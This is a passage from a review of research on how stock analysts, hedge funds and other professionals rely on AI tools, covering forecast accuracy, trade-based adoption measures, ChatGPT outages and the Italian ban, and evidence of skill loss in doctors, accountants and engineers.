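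The results could also reflect which analysts cite FactSet. The share of reports citing it rose from about 25% to nearly 50% around the launch, so the later group includes many reports that would not have cited it earlier. Before the launch, FactSet's users tended to be less experienced, work at smaller brokerages and cover more companies. Early users of AI are probably unusual too, since 58% of analysts surveyed by Christ and colleagues were reluctant to adopt it for research.

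Adjusting for each analyst accounts for fixed differences between analysts, but not for an analyst's choice to use FactSet for companies she knows less well. Also adjusting for each pairing of analyst and company shrank the decline from 0.157 to 0.097, a result that could plausibly be due to chance. In another check, the researchers classified analysts by whether they had ever cited FactSet, and left out those who cited it in some years but not others. The decline was then 0.100 and less likely to be due to chance. Selection may therefore account for part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

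Analysts in the comparison group may also have used AI tools such as ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues argue that this would make their estimates of Mercury's effect too small, which is true if those tools also reduce accuracy. But Bertomeu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts' forecasts became less accurate when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, which suggests that it had been helping them. If ChatGPT was also helping the analysts who did not cite FactSet, the comparison would exaggerate any harm from Mercury.

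### Brokerages that invest in AI

In *Beyond Automation*, a study in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Shanthikumar and Yoo compared whole investment banks and found that those that had invested more in AI tended to produce better forecasts. They propose that AI speeds up work on public documents and that analysts use the time saved to gather private information, for example by talking to a company's managers.

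Their results fit this account. Analysts at banks that invested more in AI updated their forecasts sooner after companies filed annual reports, especially once companies had to file them in a machine-readable format. Their forecasts were also better and bolder, particularly for companies where private information mattered more and analysts could get it. These analysts also took part in more earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions, and began to cover new companies and industries. Shanthikumar and Yoo found a similar pattern after Morgan Stanley launched AskResearchGPT, its in-house research assistant.

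Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang's *AI-powered Analysts* also found that forecasts were more accurate at brokerages that made greater use of AI. The benefit was larger for analysts with less experience of the company. AI seemed to help by reducing over-optimism and decision fatigue, the decline in quality as an analyst makes one forecast after another.

This appears to contradict the FactSet study, in which busy analysts did worse. The type of tool may explain the difference. A tool that reads an annual report for an analyst reduces her work, while one that finds five more sources gives her more to check. Xue and colleagues similarly argue that their result differs from the Italian one because ChatGPT mostly took over routine tasks, while Mercury supplied extra information.

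Selection could also explain the difference. A bank that can afford a large investment in AI can also afford better analysts, more assistants and better data. AskResearchGPT allows a better test because it has a launch date, but it belongs to one bank, Morgan Stanley, and anything else that changed there around that time could look like an effect of the tool.

An employer's investment in AI is also a poor measure of how much any one analyst relies on it. Cao's *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* compared analysts with an AI model trained to predict share returns, and the model beat most of them. After "alternative data", such as satellite images of car parks, became available, analysts whose employers had built AI capabilities caught up with the model. They may have followed their employers' AI closely, or used it for routine work and thought harder about the rest.

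An analyst can forecast better with a tool and still depend on it. One whose average error falls from 20 cents to 12 with the tool might average 25 cents if it were later taken away. Kimbrough and colleagues found larger gains among analysts new to a company, which fits the theory of technology dominance, in which beginners rely on tools most. The AI may be helping these analysts learn about the company faster, or they may be producing good forecasts without learning much about it. Their accuracy would look the same in both cases as long as the AI worked.

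### An inverted U

*Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a preprint, reports that moderate use of AI made analysts' forecasts more accurate but heavy use weakened the benefit, an inverted-U relationship. AI helped more when information about a company was scarce. It improved the forecasts of low-skilled analysts but had no measurable effect on those of high-skilled analysts.

The preprint's abstract does not define "AI usage", and the meaning of the curve depends on how the researchers measured that usage. A measure based on AI-like text would identify analysts who let a tool write their reports, including some who made every forecast themselves. A measure based on a brokerage's spending would reveal little about any individual analyst. Records of how far analysts moved their forecasts towards a tool's figure would come closest to measuring reliance, but such records are rare.

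An analyst's error shrinks as the weight she gives a tool approaches the best weight, and grows once she passes it. This alone could produce both the curve and the difference between skill groups, even if nobody loses any skill. The table shows the standard deviation of the errors for two hypothetical analysts using a tool whose errors are independent of theirs and have a standard deviation of 20 cents.

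| | Working alone | Using the best weight | Copying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled analyst | 30 cents | 17 cents (weight of 0.69) | 20 cents |
| More skilled analyst | 15 cents | 12 cents (weight of 0.36) | 20 cents |

The less skilled analyst gains a great deal from the tool and is better off even if she copies it completely. The more skilled analyst gains at most 3 cents. Copying the tool would be over-reliance for her, because she would do worse than she would alone.

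The downward part of the curve could also come from selection. If analysts use AI most for the companies they understand least, their heaviest use will coincide with their worst forecasts, even if the AI improves every forecast.

### Overload, over-reliance and dependency

Information overload and over-reliance can both make forecasts worse, but they are different problems. An overloaded analyst has more material than she can check and combine, while an over-reliant analyst gives the tool's output more weight than it deserves. Suppose a tool finds 30 items about a manufacturer, and the 24th reports that the company has lost its largest customer. An analyst who runs out of time after the first ten is overloaded. An analyst who reads about the lost customer but still publishes a forecast based on the tool's sales chart, which ends before the loss, is over-reliant.

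Overload and overreliance call for different remedies. An overloaded analyst needs fewer companies to cover, or a tool that puts the most important items first. Warning her to trust the tool less could make the overload worse by giving her more to check. An analyst who relies too much on a tool needs to know where it tends to fail. More time may not help her if she sees no reason to spend it checking the tool's output.

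Xue and colleagues favour overload as the explanation, but their main tests cannot rule out over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey's research on complacency predicts that people check a tool less when they have several tasks at once, so over-reliance should also do the most damage on busy days. The comparison with a machine benchmark cannot rule out over-reliance either. If an analyst took her forecast from a tool without weighing the good information in her own report, her accuracy would fall but the benchmark model's would not.

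The researchers tested whether analysts were publishing quickly without proper review. The decline was no larger in reports published soon after a company's results, but an analyst can take two weeks to publish a report and still not check the tool's output. Stronger evidence for overload is that Mercury, at its launch, mainly retrieved and presented information, so analysts had few recommendations to follow. They could still show automation bias by overlooking information that Mercury failed to find.

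None of these tests measures dependency, because the analysts still had access to FactSet throughout. Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation for a decline that appeared within 11 months of the launch, especially since the less busy analysts showed no clear decline. If fading skill were the cause, accuracy should fall further the longer analysts use the tool. If overload were the cause, accuracy should fall at once and may recover as analysts learn to ask narrower questions. The content of reports that cite FactSet did change at once, with about two extra text sources in each of the first three quarters of 2024. A quarterly breakdown of accuracy over several years would help distinguish the two explanations.

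### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers lack the most useful record, which is the forecast an analyst makes before she opens the tool. By comparing it with the tool's output and the forecast she publishes, they could see where accuracy was lost.

| Explanation | Forecast before she opens the tool | Forecast she publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Information overload | As accurate as before she had the tool | Gets worse as the tool returns more material, even if all of it is correct |
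| Over-reliance | As accurate as before she had the tool | Gets worse mainly where the tool is wrong or has missed something |
| Loss of skill | Gets less accurate over the years | May stay accurate while the tool works |
| Selection | Was already less accurate than other analysts' | Is less accurate than other analysts' by a similar amount |

Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes an experiment in which executives forecast a share price before and after consulting ChatGPT. An investment bank could do the same by asking analysts to enter a provisional forecast before the tool opens. It could reward the accuracy of both forecasts so that analysts take the first one seriously.

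Records of each analyst's questions to the tool would show who had used it and which documents they opened afterwards. To avoid selection bias, a bank could give the tool to a random half of its teams first. It could also test for overload directly by randomly assigning some analysts to see the five most relevant items and others to see all 30. If the analysts who saw five made better forecasts, the extra items would have made the others' forecasts worse.

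A large bank has enough analysts to do this. Accuracy scores in the FactSet study had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so detecting a difference of 0.157 at two standard errors would take about 730 independent forecasts from each group. The average team in the study followed 22 companies and revised its forecast for each about five times a year. At that rate, JPMorgan's 91 teams in the sample would produce about 10,000 forecasts a year. The bank would need more than 730 per group because forecasts by the same team are not fully independent, and more still to compare busy with less busy analysts, but a bank of that size could probably get a useful answer within a year or two.

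## Fund managers' reliance inferred from their trades

Portfolio managers rarely publish forecasts that researchers could check, but large managers in the United States must disclose their shareholdings every quarter in 13F filings. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, *Review of Financial Studies*, 2025) uses these filings to estimate how much hedge funds rely on ChatGPT, without direct information about the software they use. It covers 644 hedge fund companies from the start of 2016 to the third quarter of 2024.

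### How the measure works

The researchers gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked it 14 questions about the next quarter, such as whether the company expected its revenue or employment to change. Each answer was a score from −1 (a fall) to 1 (a rise).

For each hedge fund company and quarter, the researchers then ran two regressions to explain the changes in its holdings. The first used five financial variables: a company's market value, its book value relative to that market value, its return on assets, its share return and the change in analysts' recommendations. The second added ChatGPT's 14 scores. R-squared is the share of the variation that a regression explains, and the measure is the gain in R-squared:

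GenAI Reliance = R² with ChatGPT's scores − R² without them

Suppose the financial variables explain 10% of the variation in trading at each of two funds, one with 60 stocks and one with 420. The R-squared values here are invented.

| | Fund with 60 stocks | Fund with 420 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| R² without ChatGPT's scores | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R² with ChatGPT's scores | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| GenAI Reliance | 0.23 | 0.09 |
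| Average gain from 14 sets of random numbers | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| F statistic | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| F needed to pass at the 1% level | about 2.6 | about 2.1 |

The smaller portfolio has the higher GenAI Reliance but shows no sign of ChatGPT's influence. Adding a variable to a regression never lowers R-squared, even if the variable is useless, and raises it most when there are few stocks to explain. Goyal (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, a conference discussion of an earlier draft, pointed out that by this measure every hedge fund has always used ChatGPT, even before it existed. The average score in the sample was 0.26, but most of the data come from before ChatGPT's release, so the score does not mean that ChatGPT drove 26% of the funds' trading.

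To decide which funds had adopted generative AI, Sheng and colleagues used a partial F-test, which allows for the number of stocks and added variables:

F = (gain in R² / 14) / ((1 − R² with the scores) / (number of stocks − 20))

The 20 is the number of coefficients in the larger regression. If ChatGPT's scores were unrelated to a fund's trades, F would average about 1 and would exceed the threshold in the table's last row only 1% of the time. F exceeds that threshold for the fund with 420 stocks but not for the one with 60.

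### From trades to adoption rates

Before 2021, about 3% of hedge funds passed the test. Chance alone would produce 1%, so the researchers estimate that another 2% happened to trade in ways that resembled ChatGPT's signals. By the end of 2022, 23% passed, and subtracting the 2% gives an adoption rate of 21%.

They also worked with a research firm to survey hedge fund managers in 2025. Thirty-three funds from their sample took part, and the adoption dates the managers gave closely match the dates estimated from trades.

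| | Adoption inferred from trades | Adoption reported by 33 funds |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 2% | 6% |
| End of 2022 | 21% | 21% |
| 2023 | over 40% | 33% |
| 2024 | close to 60% | 63% |

The exact match in 2022 is partly luck, because 21% of 33 funds is only seven funds, and the true share among similar funds could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 35%. Managers also had to remember when they began using generative AI. Still, both sources show a steep rise after 2021. Of the funds that used generative AI, 91% said they used it to process data or text, such as earnings calls. Nearly 90% said it had some influence on their investment decisions, and more than half called that influence moderate or significant.

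The score may track adoption across the industry reasonably well, but the survey gives much weaker support for using it to judge a particular fund. After funds reported adopting generative AI, their GenAI Reliance was only 0.034 to 0.045 higher than would otherwise be expected, while scores across the sample had a standard deviation of 0.218. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen adopter would score higher than a randomly chosen non-adopter about 55% of the time.

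### Trading like ChatGPT without using it

A manager who listens carefully to an earnings call may reach the same view as ChatGPT. If a company's executives say that orders are strong and they plan to hire, ChatGPT will give high scores for demand and employment, and a good manager may buy the shares without any help. Sheng and colleagues partly addressed this by adding counts of positive and negative words in each call to both regressions. Their main results held, but word counts capture much less of a call than a careful listener would.

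The low pass rate before 2021 is better evidence for the measure. If many managers naturally traded like ChatGPT, they should have passed the test before ChatGPT was available. Goyal found the low rate puzzling. ChatGPT predicts share returns well and at least some hedge funds are good at their jobs, so he would expect their trades to have matched its signals in 2017 too.

A false-positive rate from before 2021 may also be too low for later years. Inflation and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and several of the 14 questions concern wages, input prices and the cost of capital. Managers who paid more attention to these subjects that year would have looked more like ChatGPT users even if they did all the reading themselves. In one check, the researchers also identified "early adopters" from trades in the first half of 2022, but OpenAI released the first GPT-3.5 model only in March of that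 year and ChatGPT at the end of November. Some of these funds may have used earlier models, but others may just have been good at reading calls.

The measure also ignores the direction of trades. Goyal noted that a fund that consistently did the opposite of what ChatGPT's scores suggested would receive a high reliance score. The measure may miss fast users because it compares trades in one quarter with scores from the end of the previous quarter. A hedge fund that used ChatGPT to trade within an hour of a February call would have finished trading on it long before the April-to-June trades that the measure compares with that call.

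A model can predict a manager's trades even if the manager does not use it. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) predicted the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behaviour. A close match between a model's predictions and a manager's trades may therefore show only that the manager is predictable.

### Higher returns, but not for everyone

Sheng and colleagues calculated what each company's disclosed holdings earned over the following quarter, then estimated abnormal returns, which are returns above or below those expected from the shares' exposure to market-wide risks. The link between GenAI Reliance and abnormal returns strengthened from the third quarter of 2022. Abnormal returns for a fund at the 75th percentile of the score improved by 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points a quarter, or about 2–4% a year, relative to those for a fund at the 25th.

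The estimate was 3–5% in an early abstract by Sheng, 1.8–3.5% in a May 2025 draft by Sheng and colleagues, and 2–4% in the August 2025 version. Ivy College of Business' *Generative AI and Asset Management*, a notice about the published paper, also gives 2–4%. The August version and the notice both describe this as the difference between funds that adopted generative AI and funds that did not, but the calculation compares funds with high and low scores. Before mid-2022, higher-scoring funds did slightly worse than others, and the end of that shortfall accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the estimated gain. The figures leave out fees, bets against shares and trades within a quarter, so they are not the returns that clients received.

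The gain was concentrated among larger, older and more active hedge funds. At hedge fund firms that had advertised for AI specialists before ChatGPT's release, a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with an extra 1.32 percentage points of return a quarter, compared with 0.25 at other hedge funds. Signals about individual companies helped more than signals about the economy.

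Investment companies that do not run hedge funds, such as mutual fund managers, also used more generative AI, but they showed no clear benefit. After mid-2022, those with higher scores had lower raw returns and only slightly higher abnormal returns. Sheng and colleagues suggest that these companies have narrower mandates, fewer specialists and less data to combine with the tool.

The researchers also compared trades that agreed with the AI signal with trades that did not. They treated the signal as a recommendation to buy a stock if adding ChatGPT's scores to the regression raised the predicted purchase, and as a recommendation to sell if adding them lowered it. Trades that agreed with the signal earned an average of 2.57% over the next quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that disagreed.

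This gap is weaker evidence than it appears. It covers the period from 2016, so most of the trades came before ChatGPT. The researchers multiplied each stock's return by the percentage change in the holding, which lets a few very large purchases dominate the average, and the median returns were only 0.35% and 0.04%. They also derived the "recommendations" from a regression fitted to the fund's own trades, so the fund's largest trades tend to agree with them automatically. A more informative result is that, after mid-2022, funds with higher scores earned more on trades that agreed with the recommendations but not measurably more on trades that disagreed.

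If ChatGPT did cause the higher returns, hedge funds on average gained from relying on it, but the gain does not show whether they relied on it too much or came to depend on it. A team that uses ChatGPT to cover more earnings calls and a team that has lost the skill of reading them could have the same GenAI Reliance and the same returns. The filings also combine the decisions of everyone at a company, so they cannot show whose judgement has changed.

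The advantage may not last as more funds adopt the same tools. In 2022, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider for stocks that high-scoring hedge funds held more of, as happens when some traders know more than others. By 2024, when most hedge funds appeared to use generative AI, Sheng and colleagues no longer found this effect. Share prices also reacted faster to earnings news for stocks that these funds held more of, which leaves less time to profit from reading an earnings call well.

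### Funds that let AI drive the strategy

An older group of AI funds lost its advantage. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) studied hedge funds that use AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. They classified a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for these purposes. Their data cover the performance of 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024.

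Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6% a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. After that, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage, so the arrival of weaker newcomers does not explain the decline.

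Chen and colleagues compared AI-driven funds with other funds under the same adviser to check whether the AI-driven funds did well only because better firms ran them. The AI-driven funds earned about 35 basis points more a month. This makes the quality of the firm a less likely explanation, although a firm may give its best researchers to its AI fund.

Chen and colleagues classed 2.7% of the hedge funds in their sample as AI-driven in 2023, while Sheng and colleagues put adoption that year at over 40%. The two figures measure different things. A stock-picking fund whose analysts use ChatGPT to summarise earnings calls could count as an adopter for Sheng and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues would count it as AI-driven only if its stated strategy used AI to predict prices. Chen and colleagues also count individual funds, many of which trade currencies, bonds or commodities, while Sheng and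 colleagues count management companies that disclose US shareholdings.

*Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a report by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, shows a similar divide. Funds that promoted their use of AI were a small share of the industry and did not perform significantly better or worse than others, while asset managers were using generative AI without building a fund's strategy around it. Counting AI funds would miss most of that use, which is also the kind most likely to affect a human manager's judgement.

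### Whether AI makes funds trade alike

AI-driven funds' returns barely move together, though they should if the funds all follow similar models. The average correlation between two of these funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds in the same strategy category. An investor who divided her money equally among many funds, each with an annual volatility of 10%, would have an overall volatility of about 3.5% if every pair had a correlation of 0.124. At 0.021, it would be about 1.4%, because the funds' gains and losses would cancel out more often.

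This is good evidence against the idea that using AI necessarily makes funds trade alike, but the result has changed. The August 2025 draft, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds. Both findings could be true if, for example, funds' total returns move together less while the part that market-wide risks do not explain moves together more. A low average correlation is also weak evidence of how funds will behave in a crisis. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar positions all cut them at once and suffered extreme losses.

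Funds that build their own models may also differ more from one another than funds that ask the same few chat assistants to read the same documents. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites research that found a correlation of 0.78 between sentiment measures from two leading language models. Managers who receive similar readings can still make different trades, because they have different clients, limits and existing holdings. AI-driven funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, so their diversity is weak evidence of diversity among the far larger number of funds that use language models for research.

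The strongest claims that AI makes investors trade alike come from theoretical models. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, calculate how long a profitable trading signal takes to lose half its value:

half-life in months = 0.693 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the signal's ordinary monthly rate of decay, and δ is the extra decay that AI causes. δ rises with the share of institutions using AI and the correlation between their signals. With θ at 0.012 and no AI, the signal's half-life is about 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and their signals have a correlation of 0.6, the half-life falls to about 18 months. Meng and Chen also report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but this figure comes from a simulation calibrated to 13F filings, so it is not direct evidence that real portfolios converged.

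*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a companion paper by Meng and Chen (2026), proposes a model in which people who rely on AI gradually get worse at valuing assets themselves. Returning to independent judgement then becomes less attractive, so investors may keep trading alike even after the pressures that led them to adopt AI have eased.

Meng and Chen tested the model on 13F filings from 10,957 institutions. Among institutions they classify as AI users, returns varied about as much in periods of market stress as in calm periods. Among the others, returns varied 41% more under stress. Meng and Chen interpret this as a sign that AI users make the same mistakes in both conditions, but they acknowledge that the test is weak because the data are quarterly and cover few crises. They also estimated the share of institutions using AI from how similar portfolios had become, so that estimate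 is not independent evidence that AI caused the similarity.

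## What happens when the tool is taken away

Fund managers' filings and analysts' published forecasts come from people who still have their tools, so they cannot show how well those people would work without them. But sometimes a tool disappears without warning. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy until 28 April. ChatGPT has also had outages lasting hours while stock markets were open. Analysts published less and investors traded less during these interruptions, but that alone does not show that anyone had lost a skill. Studies of doctors, accountants and engineers come closer to testing for skill loss.

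### Italian analysts during the ChatGPT ban

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared analysts in Italy with analysts in other countries who covered the same Italian companies. They located each analyst by the country code of their office phone number. The sample had 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy, covering 112 companies. Because both groups followed the same companies in the same months, company news is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

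For each company and month, the researchers recorded whether analysts in Italy had issued at least one forecast, and whether foreign analysts had. During the ban, the likelihood of at least one forecast fell by 10.9% for the analysts in Italy relative to the foreign analysts. The number of forecasts the analysts in Italy issued fell by 0.29 per company per month. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, describes this as a 29.0% fall, but 0.29 is a number of forecasts. The fall was about 7% of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual variation between companies and months.

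The true effect could be larger, because some analysts may have reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location. It could also be smaller, because the researchers compared the ban period with January to March, and analysts in Italy may publish less every April, when Italy has a public holiday that most other European countries lack.

The version published in 2025, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, makes a seasonal explanation less likely. It reports that Italian analysts' writing showed fewer signs of AI during the ban. The fall in forecasts was also larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted and among those with a technical background, the two groups most likely to miss ChatGPT. Forecasts became less accurate and relied more on information about the industry. This greater reliance would make sense if ChatGPT had been helping analysts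 read each company's own documents.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines US share trading during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university in Singapore report different falls in trading volume. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) gives a fall of roughly 10% of the average level, while the later *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) gives about 6%.

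Trading volume did not drop noticeably until about 30 minutes into an outage. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to process information rather than to place orders, because losing a tool for placing orders should have reduced volume at once. A trader who has just read ChatGPT's summary of an announcement can still act on it, but half an hour later she may have no new summaries. Volume fell more for companies that had just released news, and for companies with more "transient" institutional investors, which buy and sell frequently. Professionals therefore seem to have been among the users, although the data do not identify who was using ChatGPT.

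Eight outages are a small sample. Trading in different shares tends to rise and fall together, so a few unusually quiet afternoons could affect the result even if the data cover many companies. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) offers some reassurance because it covers 21 outages from 2023 and 2024. Trading by private investors was 5.6% lower during these outages than at the same times on the five previous trading days.

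The two studies disagree about whether markets were better off with ChatGPT. Both found that prices moved less during outages. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer people were trading on good information. According to He, ChatGPT gives private investors similar views, which leads them to overreact together. When ChatGPT was working, prices fell further in the few minutes after private investors sold heavily, then rebounded over the next few days, as one would expect if those investors had overreacted. Prices did not reverse in this way after they bought.

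Both effects may exist. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, but that the benefits of language models for market efficiency peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version of the hedge fund study by Sheng and colleagues also used outages, as further evidence that ChatGPT had raised funds' returns.

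An outage of one tool is a weaker test of dependence now than it was in 2023. Cheng told Lee that large institutions usually have several competing tools, such as Claude and Gemini. If an analyst switches to Claude when ChatGPT fails, her work may hardly change even if she could not do it without AI.

### Why a fall in output may not mean a loss of skill

Suppose an analyst published 20 forecasts a month before ChatGPT existed and 25 a month once she had it. If she publishes 20 a month during a ban, her output has fallen by a fifth, but only to its level before ChatGPT. If she publishes 16, she is publishing fewer than she did before she had the tool, and either lost skill or the disruption caused by the ban could explain it.

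The Italian study cannot distinguish between these two cases because its comparison period begins in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation because ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, which is little time for an experienced analyst to forget how to forecast.

Trading volume is even less informative about skill. An investor who could do the analysis herself may still wait for ChatGPT before trading if she expects it to return within two hours. The outage studies therefore provide good evidence that investors found the tool useful, but almost no evidence of what they could do without it.

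### Software developers under the same ban

Software developers' work leaves a detailed public record on GitHub, a site where they store and share code, so researchers could study the effects of the Italian ban day by day. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that releases by Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. Releases are finished versions of a program that others can download, and about 2.4% of these developers published one on an average day. The study's other measures of output did not change clearly, and developers who listed no organisation were not measurably affected. The researchers suggested that developers had spent time finding ways around the ban.

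A year later, they replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers and reaches a different conclusion. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, although they completed slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took a long time to correct.

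*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and novices had gained the most productivity from having it. This seems to contradict the finding that novices did more without ChatGPT. Both could be true if novices started by writing simple code themselves and slowed down when they reached problems they could not solve, but neither study tests this.

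The developers' use of new programming languages also fell by 8.4% during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them learn. However, GitHub records don't show how much of their code developers understand, and someone who writes a first program in a new language with ChatGPT's help may be unable to write a second one alone.

These results are a reason for caution when studying a similar interruption at an investment firm, because an estimate based on one rare event over two days can look large and then disappear with more data. The developers also kept access to GitHub Copilot, an AI code-completion tool, so they lost only part of their AI help.

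### Lost skill, unformed skill and adjustment costs

People may do worse without a tool than they did with it because the tool is better than they are. Beyond that, there are three reasons why they may do worse than a person who never had the tool:

- **Lost skill:** they could once do the task well unaided, but their ability has faded.
- **Unformed skill:** they have always had the tool and never learned to do the task without it.
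- **Adjustment cost:** they still have the skill, but need time to rebuild their routines.

In this invented example, three analysts take a test of analysing a company's accounts without AI. All three can look the same on the first day.

| | Score before she had the tool | First day without it | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | 75 | 55 | 60 |
| Unformed skill | None, because she has always had it | 55 | 57 |
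| Adjustment cost | 75 | 55 | 75 |

When the tool is taken away, an analyst who only has to adjust to working without it needs a little time, one who has lost a skill needs practice, and one who never learned the skill needs teaching.

Whether a drop in performance counts as lost skill or temporary adjustment depends partly on how much time is allowed for recovery. A skill that takes three weeks to return might seem intact in a long study, but it would be of little use to a trader in a four-day market crisis.

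### Doctors who found fewer growths

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of experienced endoscopists at several Polish centres who had started using AI that marks possible precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures, according to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. After several months of using it, they found one in only 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, a fall of about a fifth.

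Needing time to adjust to working without AI is a less natural explanation here than it would be after a sudden outage, because these doctors were still doing some procedures without it. They also had an earlier record of working without AI, so the problem cannot be that they never learned the skill.

But the study compared procedures before and after the AI arrived, and the later patients may have been younger or healthier, with fewer growths to find. The clinics may also have become busier, leaving the doctors less time for each patient. Nobody knows how many growths the doctors missed in either period. A group of similar doctors who never had the AI would have helped to show whether detection rates were falling anyway. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) includes this study among earlier evidence that it describes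 as largely correlational.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. A doctor who is used to seeing the AI mark suspicious areas may look less carefully when no marks appear.

The result is most relevant to investment work that involves searching for something rare. An analyst who reads a 200-page filing for signs of trouble also has to stay alert and may never learn what she missed. If a tool normally highlights unusual items for her, she could plausibly become worse at noticing them without it. The study is much less relevant to deciding whether a company is worth its price, where the difficulty is weighing facts the analyst has already found.

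### Accountants who had forgotten routine tasks

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that removed software its accountants had relied on for more than a decade. According to Qazinform, many of the accountants had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks.

In some ways, this is the closest case to investing, because the accountants were finance professionals who used the software in their real jobs and had many years to lose their skills. An analyst who has let software adjust companies' accounts for ten years could easily be in the same position. The case also shows that a loss can stay hidden while the software works, since the firm had little reason to test a skill that nobody was using.

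However, one firm cannot show how common the problem is. Without test scores from before the software arrived, it is also hard to tell how much skill each accountant lost. Some staff usually leave and others join over ten years, so such a firm may have some people who forgot the task and others who never learned it. The tasks were routine and followed set procedures, which people may forget more readily than they lose the judgement to decide whether a company's managers are too optimistic. The firm may also have been right to let an accountant forget the task if she can relearn it in an afternoon with a manual.

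### Engineers who learned less from a task

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The others had only documentation and online resources. Both groups completed the task, but in a quiz on what they had learned, those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Qazinform reports that the AI users had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors in code.

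This is evidence of unformed skill rather than lost skill, because the quiz tested what the engineers had learned from the task. Random assignment also makes the result easier to interpret than the endoscopists' results, because the AI should have been the only systematic difference between the groups. With 26 people in each group, a gap of 17 points is larger than two standard errors if the standard deviation of the scores is below about 31 points, which is likely for a quiz marked out of 100.

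A junior analyst could have a similar experience the first time she values a bank. If an AI assistant builds the model for her, she may not learn why a bank's debts need different treatment from a manufacturer's. The engineers' difficulty with errors is a bad sign for firms that expect junior staff to check AI output, because those staff would be least prepared for that part of the job.

But the trial covered only one task. An analyst values many banks over several years, and her managers question her about the results, so she has more chances to learn what she missed the first time. She might also use the time AI saves to study more companies. Longer studies of students suggest such losses can last beyond a single session. Liu and colleagues cite two. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, secondary school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version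 designed to work more like a tutor partly prevented this. In the other, Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

### People who gave up sooner

A person may also do worse without AI because she stops trying. Liu and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each experiment, one group worked on problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, which could give the right answer immediately. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

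| | Solved without AI: had AI earlier | Solved without AI: never had it | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. To ensure that everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the AI assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 3% of the group with the assistant and 26% of the group without it. The researchers were therefore comparing nearly everyone in the first group with mostly the better performers in the second.

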